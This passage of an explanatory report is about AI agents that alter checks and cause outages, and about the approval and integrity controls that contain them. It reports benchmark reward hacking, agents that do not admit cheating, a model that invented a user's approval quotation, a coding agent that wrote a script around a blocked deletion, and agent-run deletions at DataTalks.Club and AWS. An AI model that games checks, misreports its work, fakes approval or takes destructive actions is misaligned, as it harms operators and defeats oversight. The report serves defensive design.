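Task difficulty may also affect cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that involve tools, and found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Zhong and colleagues had found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks. Both results can be true. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution exists at any difficulty, and an agent may need to understand a complicated program even to cheat. In Thaman's tasks, an honest solution exists but becomes harder to reach, so a shortcut becomes more attractive. Repair work is closer to Thaman's tasks, which suggests that a good record on simple faults is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a difficult one.

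A test result can depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its tasks reliable for measuring anything that long, but the gap shows how misleading a pass rate alone can be.

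Asking an agent afterward whether it cheated is unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Thaman found that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving.

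### Different remedies for incomplete and alterable checks

An incomplete check passes some outcomes the owners don't want, such as the network rule that blocks everything. If the agent can alter the check, it can loosen the check to pass whatever it has already done. ImpossibleBench adds a check that is wrong because it rejects the outcome the owners want.

| Countermeasure | Effect on an incomplete check | Effect on an alterable check |
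|---|---|---|
| Make the check read-only | None | Prevents edits |
| Run a second check that the agent cannot see | Can expose what the first check misses | Can expose work that passed only because the agent edited the first check |
| Give the agent data from the live system | Helps it respect needs that the check omits | None |
| Let the agent report a problem | Helps if the agent recognizes the gap | Gives it an alternative to editing |

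The benchmark *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap with hidden tests. Agents build complete programs, from small file readers to operating system kernels, while working to a visible set of tests. The hidden tests then check whether each program meets its specification. A team could test Kubernetes patches in a similar way by letting the agent see the scanner's findings, then testing real calls between services in a separate copy of the cluster. For `prescription-service`, three test requests would reveal the faulty network rule.

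Locking the scanner's rules would not have helped with that patch, since the model never touched them. But an agent can sometimes change which rules apply, even without access to the scanner. With kube-score, for example, a line in the configuration file can exempt an object from a rule. Exemptions are useful for the monitoring program that needs unusual privileges, but an agent allowed to edit the file can also add them. A team can tell kube-score to ignore these lines or have a person approve each one.

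### From coding tasks to running systems

Coding agents and repair agents both often try again after a failed check. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Retries help STRATUS too, though they may also give it more chances to find a change that satisfies the measurements without fixing the fault.

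Tests usually sit in the same repository as the code, and ImpossibleBench deliberately made them editable. Alarms and scanners, by contrast, often run in a separate system under another account, so an agent may be unable to alter them. The coding results are therefore better evidence of what agents do when they can change a check than of how often they will be able to.

A running system also provides evidence that may be missing from a coding test. If a patch cuts off the pharmacy, requests start to fail, and an agent using a health measure like the one in STRATUS could detect the failures and undo the patch. But some prescriptions may have failed to go through by then.

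Agents appear to get around restrictions far less often in everyday use than in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring found Fable 5.1 doing so in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The agent could in practice alter this check because it controlled the evidence the check relied on.

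The low rate does not contradict the much higher ones from tests, since most everyday responses offer nothing to get around. Suppose one response in 1,000 involves a restriction that stands in the model's way, and the model gets around it 10% of the time:

`0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 = 0.01%`

For a repair agent, the rate per opportunity matters more than the rate per response. An agent that works on failing systems all day will meet blocked commands, alarms that won't clear and contradictory rules much more often than an agent answering ordinary requests.

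## DataTalks.Club and AWS Cost Explorer: two outages during changes made by agents

Agents in ImpossibleBench edited tests to pass them, but an agent can also change a record that a command depends on without gaining anything by it. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code unpacked an archive into the folder where it was running Terraform, then ran a command that deleted the live system of DataTalks.Club. The online community offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and more than 100,000 people have signed up. Its founder described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The two accounts agree on the main events.

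### A hundred resources instead of six

Alexey Grigorev wanted to move a new project's website to AWS. He added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform so that the two could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it. The development and production versions of the course platform already shared one state file, so a single `destroy` command could delete both.

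At about 10 PM he started deploying from a new computer. He thought the state file was in Amazon's S3 storage, but it was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything in the code, about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He noticed the number, but the agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission and was already applying the plan. By the time he stopped it, Terraform had created some of the resources.

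Grigorev told the agent to use Amazon's command-line tool to identify which resources were new, and to delete only those. In the interview he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While the agent was deleting resources one by one, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive across. He told the agent about the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He believed the clean-up was finished, but it was still running.

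Some resources were hard to delete individually, and the agent proposed `terraform destroy` instead. It reasoned that Terraform had created them, so deleting them through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this made sense and let the agent proceed. He had not noticed that it had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one.

The table reconstructs the three records from his accounts. "New resources" are the ones that the interrupted `apply` created.

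| Step | Code | State file in use | Live system | What `destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change of computer | Course platform | Course platform | Course platform | Course platform |
| `plan` on the new computer | Course platform and new site | None | Course platform | Nothing |
| Interrupted `apply` | Course platform and new site | New resources | Course platform and new resources | New resources |
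| Agent deletes resources one by one | Course platform and new site | New resources | Course platform and remaining new resources | Remaining new resources |
| Agent unpacks the archive | Course platform, perhaps with the new site | Course platform | Course platform and remaining new resources | Course platform |
| Agent runs `destroy` | Course platform, perhaps with the new site | Empty | Any remaining new resources | Nothing |

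The code in the last two rows is uncertain because the archive contained the whole folder, so the agent may have replaced the code too. Either way, `destroy` would have deleted the same resources.

### Why the same command was safe and then disastrous

Before the agent unpacked the archive, its argument for `destroy` was sound. The state file listed only the new resources, so the command should have removed those and left the course platform alone. Using `destroy` was arguably safer than deleting resources one by one, which required the agent to judge whether each one belonged to production.

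With the older state file in place, the command deleted the platform. It also could not have finished the clean-up, because the older file did not list the new resources.

One state file correctly listed the new resources and the other correctly listed production, so checking either file for errors would have found nothing. Comparing the code with the live system would not have helped either. After the swap, an ordinary `plan` would probably have looked much better than the one at 10 PM, with at most a few changes left to make for the new site.

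The list of resources that `destroy` was about to delete would have revealed the problem. Terraform normally shows this list and waits for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. He saw the command and the agent's reason for it, and both looked right to him.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". That mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss of the platform. If the state file had stayed on the old computer, `destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. The platform was lost because the correct state file was restored in the middle of a clean-up that relied on the new laptop's state file. Similarly, in the DynamoDB outage, one Enactor brought back an old plan just as another was deleting old plans.

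### The missing backups

The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM. The event log showed the latest backup, but he couldn't open it because the automated snapshots had been deleted along with the database.

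In the interview, he attributes this to AWS, which he says deletes a managed database's backups along with the database. In his newsletter, he adds that the deletion request was to delete everything, so the request's settings may also have been a cause.

Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff replied within 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see in his console. Apparently his account, and therefore the agent, had no access to it. They restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, he planned how to rescue the course in progress, but without the snapshot the data for older courses would have been lost permanently.

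Grigorev made several changes:

- He moved the state file to S3, so it no longer depends on one computer.
- He gave the new site its own Terraform project, as the agent had first advised.
- He turned on deletion protection for the database, both in Terraform and in AWS.
- He set up backups outside Terraform. Every night a program also builds a database from the latest automated backup, runs a simple query to check that it works, and then stops it.
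- He took away the agent's permission to run Terraform commands or write files. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

Moving the state file to shared storage would have prevented the duplicates, and a file unpacked on Grigorev's computer should no longer be able to replace it. But `destroy` is still unsafe, because the shared file always lists production. Separating the projects protects the course platform from a clean-up of the new site. Deletion protection would probably have saved the data that night, though Grigorev points out that someone with enough access can switch it off.

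He kept both projects in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. For anything more serious, he says, an agent should have no access to the production database. He mentions a post in which another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing.

### Grigorev's view of the fault

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. He had let the agent handle `plan`, `apply` and `destroy`, which removed the last safety layer, and he had never fully tested his backups. In the interview he says Claude is not to blame. But he also says he would never have made this mistake by hand, because he knows what happens when someone puts the production state file in the working folder and runs `destroy`.

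Grigorev's second remark reflects worse on the agent than his verdict does. By his account, the agent had been explicitly told to leave production alone and had unpacked the file itself, so it had the information it needed to see the danger. Grigorev was responsible for the conditions, including the skipped permission requests and the shared setup. But the agent still made an error that he thinks a competent engineer would have avoided, and anyone deciding how much access to give such an agent should count that error as the agent's.

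### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

Amazon has distinguished much more sharply between human and AI error. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

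Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as extremely limited and says no customer contacted the company about it. Afterward it introduced safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production.

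The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), changes by Kiro usually need two people to sign off. Both sides therefore accept that someone had too much access, but they disagree about whether that makes the outage a human error.

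Amazon is right that a narrower role could have blocked the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made a similar point in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, saying that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. But the excess permission only made the deletion possible. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro's decision to delete a working environment was also a cause.

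The Verge's writer doubts that an engineer would have scrapped and rebuilt the system except in dire circumstances. That may be too confident, because infrastructure tools routinely replace a resource when they can't change a setting in place, and an engineer who believed the command could reach only a test system might have done the same. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Judging that claim requires knowing how often engineers and agents make destructive mistakes when they have the same access.

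Deleting and recreating an environment can also look like a correct repair if the only standard is the end result. An environment freshly built from the code should have no drift, and comparing it with the code doesn't account for the hours between deletion and recreation. STRATUS's commit rule doesn't account for that time either. It is unknown whether Kiro used any such standard.

### What public evidence cannot settle

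AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. A February 24, 2026 column, *What really caused that AWS outage in December?*, says AWS has confirmed that Kiro did, but the AWS comments it quotes deal only with permissions.

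In the same column, an AWS spokesperson said the engineer "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had". AWS would not say what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied, and who was at fault depends heavily on that exchange. If Kiro clearly proposed to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, "user error" is a fair description. If Kiro asked something vague, such as whether it should clean up the environment, the engineer did not know what they were approving. The engineer may also have turned off approval requests, which would mean that they chose to let Kiro act without approval and Kiro decided on the deletion by itself. This would fit what a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times, that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

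Amazon says that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action, but Kiro's public documentation is less clear. *Autopilot*, a page updated in May 2026, describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking at each step. *Privacy and security* says that every command needs approval by default, unless the user has put it on a trusted list. The second page may qualify the first, but file edits in the default mode need no approval. Amazon's engineers may also have used different settings in December 2025. The documentation warns that a request to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration files, and it makes the user responsible for everything the agent does.

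The size of the outage is also disputed. Amazon said publicly that it affected one of 39 regions worldwide. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* objects that customers lost Cost Explorer across AWS's entire mainland China partition, a separate division of its cloud. Both could be accurate if one region provides Cost Explorer for the whole partition. The newsletter also says that Kiro used CloudFormation to tear down and replace the environment, but gives no source.

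The Financial Times described a second outage, which involved the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore doesn't settle what role the AI tool played in the outage.

### An outdated wiki

Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its retail site in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of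 them. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Nolan quotes Amazon as saying that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI". That is a narrow reading of Amazon's own explanation, since the agent presented the contents of an out-of-date wiki as current advice. An engineer reading the wiki directly could have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the age of the page. Amazon blames the person who acted on the advice, much as it blamed the Cost Explorer outage on the person whose permissions Kiro used.

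### A replaced record and a disputed permission

Grigorev knew that his agent could change production, and he had chosen to let it act without asking first. A replaced state file then changed what an apparently harmless command would delete. In the Cost Explorer case, the engineer reportedly did not know how much the role allowed, and no public evidence suggests that Kiro altered a record. Grigorev has described his own mistakes step by step, while the accounts of the Cost Explorer outage come from anonymous employees and from AWS, which sells Kiro.

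A narrower role might have prevented both outages. If Grigorev's agent had had permission to delete only the new site's resources, it would still have tried to delete the course platform because the old state file listed it, but AWS would have refused. This would have required distinguishing the two without relying on the state file, for example by using separate accounts.

Amazon's new peer review is little evidence of whether a person or an agent made the mistake, since a second reviewer can catch either kind. The Decoder, however, finds it hard to reconcile the measure with Amazon's claim that the problem was simply user error. The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by agents.

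Peer review also depends on what the reviewer sees. A colleague shown only `terraform destroy` and the agent's explanation would probably have approved it, as Grigorev did. At 10 PM he had realized something was wrong because the plan listed a hundred resources, but an hour later he was looking at a single command.

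## Who may change the baseline: approval rules and technical locks

A second person's approval protects a system only if nobody can bypass it. US federal agencies have detailed rules for this. The main catalog is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government. Another federal standard makes the catalog mandatory for federal systems, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2025). Companies can follow it voluntarily.

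Four of NIST's rules, which it calls controls, are central here. CM-2 covers the baseline, CM-3 the approval of changes, CM-5 the access people need to make them, and CM-6 the individual settings. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011; updated by NIST in 2019) explains how to apply these controls.

### How NIST controls a baseline

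The guide defines a baseline as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that "can be changed only through change control procedures". This definition is stricter than the one used so far, and would exclude Terraform code that anyone on the team can edit without review.

To write the first baseline, a team starts from a recognized secure configuration and tests it. If the configuration closes a port that an application needs, the team either solves the problem or documents an exception. Approved exceptions become part of the baseline, so a setting that a scanner flags may still be correct. The team also keeps old baselines in case it needs to restore one.

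A configuration control board, usually two or more people from different parts of the organization, approves later changes. Small systems can have a less formal board. The guide describes nine steps, shown here for a request to allow remote login through port 22 from one address:

1. An engineer requests the change.
2. The team records the request.
3. The team checks whether the change needs a review, since the board may have approved this type of change in advance.
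4. Qualified staff analyze how the open port would affect security.
5. They test the change and show the board its effects.
6. The board approves the change, perhaps with an extra safeguard.
7. Authorized staff open the port and update the records.
8. They verify that they opened it only to the intended address.
9. They close the request.

These steps depend on the access restrictions in CM-5. Without them, as Johnson and colleagues point out, nothing prevents someone from making changes outside the process. According to STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, NIST limits access to qualified and authorized people because changes can significantly affect security and privacy. The restrictions may also cover change requests and test results, which is sensible because anyone who can edit the test results can get a bad change approved.

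The guide also treats a new baseline as a sign that the organization has approved every change since the last one. An agent that adds drift to the baseline without review would therefore make a port opened by an intruder look approved. Under NIST's rules, a patch from NSync would be only a request. Reverting is different because it returns the system to a state the board has already approved. A board could reasonably approve some reverts in advance, but not reverts of settings that engineers often change to end an outage.

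### Guidance on AI agents so far

NIST wrote these controls with people in mind and has not finished adapting them to agents. In August 2025 it issued a minor release of the catalog and a concept paper on "overlays", which tailor the controls to particular uses of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and groups of agents. ("Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's term for all AI.) In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) put the volume on agents last in the series, which it planned to complete in 2027 if it has the resources. The project page listed no draft for agents as of October 20, 2026.

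The outline proposes all four configuration controls for the overlay on predictive AI, such as models that forecast equipment failures. These controls will probably appear in the volume on agents too.

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) gave more immediate advice in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and telling it clearly what the task includes. They also advise organizations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

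One of the ten practices is to secure the monitors that watch an agent. The agencies also define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. Deleting an important alarm to finish a repair would probably count, even if nobody outside the company noticed.

### How Tripwire compares fingerprints

An organization also needs to detect changes that bypassed its approval process. Kim and Spafford's *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire* gives the example of Ellen, who runs 50 computers and discovers that someone logged in at 3 AM with full privileges. The intruder deleted the audit files, so Ellen has no log of what happened.

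Kim and Spafford's program, Tripwire, can find altered files without such a log. It reads each file and calculates a *fingerprint*, a short value of fixed length that depends on the file's entire contents. The administrator stores the list of fingerprints, ideally made before the machine has ever been connected to a network. Later, perhaps every night, Tripwire calculates the fingerprints again and reports any that differ from the list. In this example, with invented fingerprints, an intruder replaces the program that checks passwords:

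| Situation | Fingerprint of the file now | Fingerprint in the list | Tripwire's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean machine | 7c1e | 7c1e | No change |
| Intruder replaces the program | b409 | 7c1e | File changed |
| Intruder also rewrites the list | b409 | b409 | No change |
| Intruder replaces the program, but the list is read-only | b409 | 7c1e | File changed |

In the third row, Tripwire works as designed, but the intruder has chosen both values it compares. To prevent this, *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) recommends keeping the baseline list on a write-protected disk or a separate, tightly controlled server.

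The intruder could instead try to alter the program in a way that keeps its old fingerprint. For a fingerprint of `n` bits, Kim and Spafford estimate that this takes about `2^(n-1)` attempts on average:

`16 bits: 2^15 = 32,768`

`128 bits: 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38`

A workstation of the time could find a match for a 16-bit fingerprint of the login program in 0.42 seconds, and for a 32-bit one in four hours. A search for a 128-bit match on 130 workstations found nothing in several weeks. Researchers have since found weaknesses in some of Tripwire's original fingerprinting methods, including MD5, and newer tools generally use longer fingerprints. With a good method, rewriting the baseline list is far easier than forging a fingerprint.

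The list does not have to be secret, because reading it doesn't help an intruder change it. A rival program, ATP, encrypted its list, so someone had to type in the key for each run or store it on the machine, where an intruder might find it. The checking program also needs protection, since an intruder could replace it with one that always reports "no change". Kim and Spafford therefore advise keeping Tripwire on read-only storage, and designed it to run without help from other programs on the machine.

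The list is most vulnerable during updates, when an administrator has to add fingerprints for legitimately installed software and an intruder could add false ones at the same time. Kim and Spafford recommend keeping all other users off the machine during an update. Tripwire can also ask the administrator about each changed file. Kim and Spafford warn against automating this too much, because "its careful review is as important as reports of changed files". An agent that automatically accepts all drift removes that review.

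Tripwire only reports changes, whereas ATP could also lock a changed file. Kim and Spafford were skeptical of automatic responses because false alarms could trigger them and attackers could trigger them deliberately to disable a service. NIST permits automatic responses. CSF Tools' *CM-3* includes an optional rule for automatic responses to unauthorized baseline changes, and *CM-3 Configuration Change Control* lists halting parts of the system and alerting staff as examples. For a service that has to stay up, an alert is usually safer.

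### Separate credentials for proposing, approving and applying

Detection only finds a change after it has been made, so teams also need locks that stop unapproved changes. For infrastructure code, the usual lock is a protected branch, which is an official line of versions in Git that the hosting service closes to direct edits. The agent writes to its own branch and opens a pull request, which a different account has to approve. The team should also cancel an approval if the agent edits the code afterward. These controls fail if the agent's account can turn off the branch protection.

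A digital signature can protect a configuration file after it leaves the repository. The approver signs the file with a private key, and the program that deploys it checks the signature with the matching public key. If the agent alters the file, the check fails, and the agent can't re-sign the file without the private key. But an old file's signature stays valid, so the deploying program also has to check the version. Signatures alone would not have stopped Amazon's automation from applying an outdated DynamoDB plan.

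With separate credentials, the agent can only propose changes, the reviewer can only approve them, and only a deployment service can change the live system. The service accepts only approved versions. NIST's catalog supports this separation. Open Security Architecture lists a rule that requires two people to authorize certain changes and another that limits who can change production systems. For systems where a failure would do the most harm, CSF Tools lists a rule that automatically blocks changes until they are approved.

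The approval must come from somewhere the agent cannot write. A deployment service that looks up the reviewer's approval on the hosting service would not accept an invented quotation like the one from Claude Fable 5.1.

Reviewers also have to approve specific changes. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan. If the state file has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform won't apply it. This would have been a strong safeguard for DataTalks.Club, where the agent had replaced the state file and the founder saw only the command. However, Terraform doesn't check the live system again before applying a saved plan, so the plan may be wrong by the time it runs.

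Even planning needs a restricted credential, because Terraform code can run another program during `plan`. If the deployment service runs `plan` on an agent's unreviewed code with full privileges, that program could change the live system before anyone has approved the code.

### What a repair agent may change

The following table applies these principles to a repair agent. It is a suggested division, since NIST has not yet published one for agents.

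| Item | Read | Propose | Approve | Apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Settings and logs, but not passwords or customer data | Any repair | No | Reversible repairs of a type that people have approved in advance |
| Code | Yes | Edits on its own branch | No | No |
| State file | A list of resources without the passwords | Adding or removing a resource | No | No |
| Checks and alarms | Yes, except hidden tests | A new rule, or a correction to a faulty one | No | No |
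| Its own configuration | Yes | Changes to instructions, tools, permissions and lasting notes | No | Temporary notes for the current task |

The agent can propose changes to everything because it may be the first to notice a mistake. If an alarm has the wrong threshold, the agent should be able to report it. Reporting also gives the agent an alternative to editing the alarm itself, as some coding agents have done with tests. The agent should not see the whole state file, because Terraform often stores passwords there in plain text.

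The table can be hard to apply because one file can belong in several rows. Infrastructure code often defines access roles, including the agent's own. An edit to that role changes the agent's permissions, even though it looks like any other code edit. A line that exempts an object from a kube-score rule also changes a check. Teams should therefore classify a change by its effect. Hosting services can help by requiring a particular reviewer for the files that define roles, alarms and exemptions.

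An agent that can directly repair live access settings may be able to give itself every other permission in the table, so permission changes are a poor choice for approval in advance, even when they seem routine.

### The agent's own configuration

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* applies drift control to the agent itself. Someone might switch off a safety filter during an incident and forget to turn it back on, which would make the agent behave differently in production than in testing. AWS rates the risk of leaving such drift unmanaged as high.

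AWS recommends an approved baseline for the agent's infrastructure and its settings: instructions, safety filters, tool permissions and decision limits. Infrastructure tools do not always manage these settings, so AWS advises keeping them in a separate store with a full version history and restricted access. Changes in production should require a written reason and a sign-off. A new instruction that alters the agent's behavior should get the same review as a code change. By that standard, someone should review Azure SRE Agent's rewritten skill file before the agent can use it.

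AWS also suggests regularly comparing the agent's settings in development, testing and production. This can reveal drift that built up over months, but it won't find a bad instruction that someone has copied to all three. To find that, the team has to compare each copy with the approved version. As long as the agent cannot write to it, a fingerprint list would work well for this, since instructions should change rarely.

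AWS's list of settings leaves out memory, which is harder to control because an agent may add to it on every task. Reviewing every note would be impractical. A team could instead review only the notes that the agent proposes to keep, such as the repair lessons that NSync saves, and delete the rest at the end of the task.

An agent's memory can also change by accident. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with the LangGraph framework. Of the 265 that have to keep conversations, memories or paused tasks, 99 (37%) were set up so that a restart would erase this data. After a restart, such an agent may repeat a mistake it had learned to avoid, even though nobody has changed its instructions.

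### Emergencies and slow approval

Approval rules can be too slow in an outage. If a service runs out of memory at 3 AM, an agent that has to wait for a board to meet can't fix it in time. NIST's guide allows staff to make an unscheduled change when there is no time for the usual process, as long as the board reviews it as soon as practical. Reviewers can consult audit records and interview whoever made the change, which should also help them decide whether to revert or adopt it.

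"As soon as practical" is vague, and people forget about emergency changes once the service has recovered. A time limit would help. For example, port 22 could close after four hours unless someone extends the limit. Cloud providers can issue credentials that expire automatically, but changes made with those credentials remain after they expire. A firewall rule normally stays until someone removes it, so the team needs a separate program to close the port. That program should warn the engineer first, because closing the port mid-repair could prolong the outage.

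Approving types of change in advance is faster still. The board might let the agent raise a service's memory limit to 512 MB at any hour, provided it records the change. The agent must not be able to edit the list of approved types, or it could approve any change by adding that type to the list.

For all other changes, the agent has to wait for approval, and its request may be lost in the meantime. LangGraph can pause a task until a person approves the next step, but Mastouri and colleagues found that a restart could erase a paused task. They confirmed the general problem by deliberately causing restarts and similar events on 12 systems, where 14 of 16 predicted failures occurred. If a task survives, the agent may still repeat a step it had already completed, which is harmless only if the step is idempotent.

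### Reviewers who approve what they cannot follow

A person who has to approve too many changes will stop reading them. Suppose an agent submits 200 changes a day and each takes three minutes to review properly, for a total of 10 hours. If 170 of them are routine types that the board has approved in advance, reviewing the other 30 takes an hour and a half.

Kim and Spafford raised the same concern about Tripwire in 1993. They warned that administrators would miss an important change in a report of thousands of trivial ones, though they gave no measurements. They let each site choose in advance which changes to report for each file. For example, a log file can grow without an alert, while any change to the login program triggers one. They preferred this to filtering a full report afterward, because a general filter may also remove the events that matter. The severity ranking in tfdrift had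 this drawback, since it hid one of the security changes.

Small, reversible steps make reviews easier and mistakes less harmful. A reviewer can judge a request to open one port more reliably than a request that also replaces a server and edits 40 labels. The best evidence for reversibility comes from STRATUS, which solved far more AIOpsLab problems when it undid failed attempts before retrying. That experiment had no human reviewers, so it supports using undo as a safeguard but doesn't show that people review small changes better. Some steps, such as deleting a database, have no reliable undo and should get a slower review.

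Independent checks can give reviewers information they can't work out for themselves. NIST's process puts testing before approval, so the board sees the effects of a change as well as the reason for it. The tests are independent only if the agent that proposed the change cannot edit them or their results.

### Baselines that people let go out of date

The third objection is that a baseline under human control is often wrong. Yang and colleagues found that engineers bypass the code during incidents. A lock on the code will not make them update it. Tripwire caught several intruders, but it also caught colleagues who had changed files without telling anyone, and administrators had to update their lists regularly because files changed for many unforeseen reasons. If updating a baseline takes a week of meetings, people will work around it.

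Agents can help update the baseline without having the power to approve changes. NSync's patches could save an engineer much of the work of updating the code, but they are not reliable enough for unattended edits. Tripwire's users welcomed a similar feature, which let them accept or reject each change as the program found it.

NIST's guide also separates two records that people often combine: the inventory, which lists the components that exist, and the baseline, which specifies how the organization has agreed to configure them. An agent could keep the inventory current by automatically adding each new server it finds. The server's settings would still need approval before they became part of the baseline, which keeps accidental settings from becoming policy unnoticed.

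### A second agent as the approver

A company might use a second agent to approve the first one's changes, since it can respond at any hour and read every line. But if both agents rely on the same record, an error in it will mislead both. Suppose the first agent mistakenly saves a note that a project allows remote login from anywhere, then proposes opening port 22 to the internet. A second agent that consults the same notes will approve the change because it matches them. If it instead consults a security policy that the first agent cannot edit, it can reject the change.

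Suppose that five of every 100 proposed changes are wrong, and the second agent catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognize. If it can recognize all five, one remains on average. If three of the five come from a false record that both agents trust, it can catch errors only among the other two:

`3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4`

The second agent therefore needs its own credentials, instructions and evidence, stored where the first agent has no write access. Running it on a different model would reduce the chance that both agents misread a setting in the same way. It may also help if the second agent examines the change before reading the first agent's explanation, because a plausible explanation can mislead a reviewer, as it did at DataTalks.Club.

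Even a separate reviewing agent will miss some errors, as the models that looked for cheating in ImpossibleBench did. A cautious company could let that agent reject any change but approve only types that people have listed in advance, and have it send everything else to a person.
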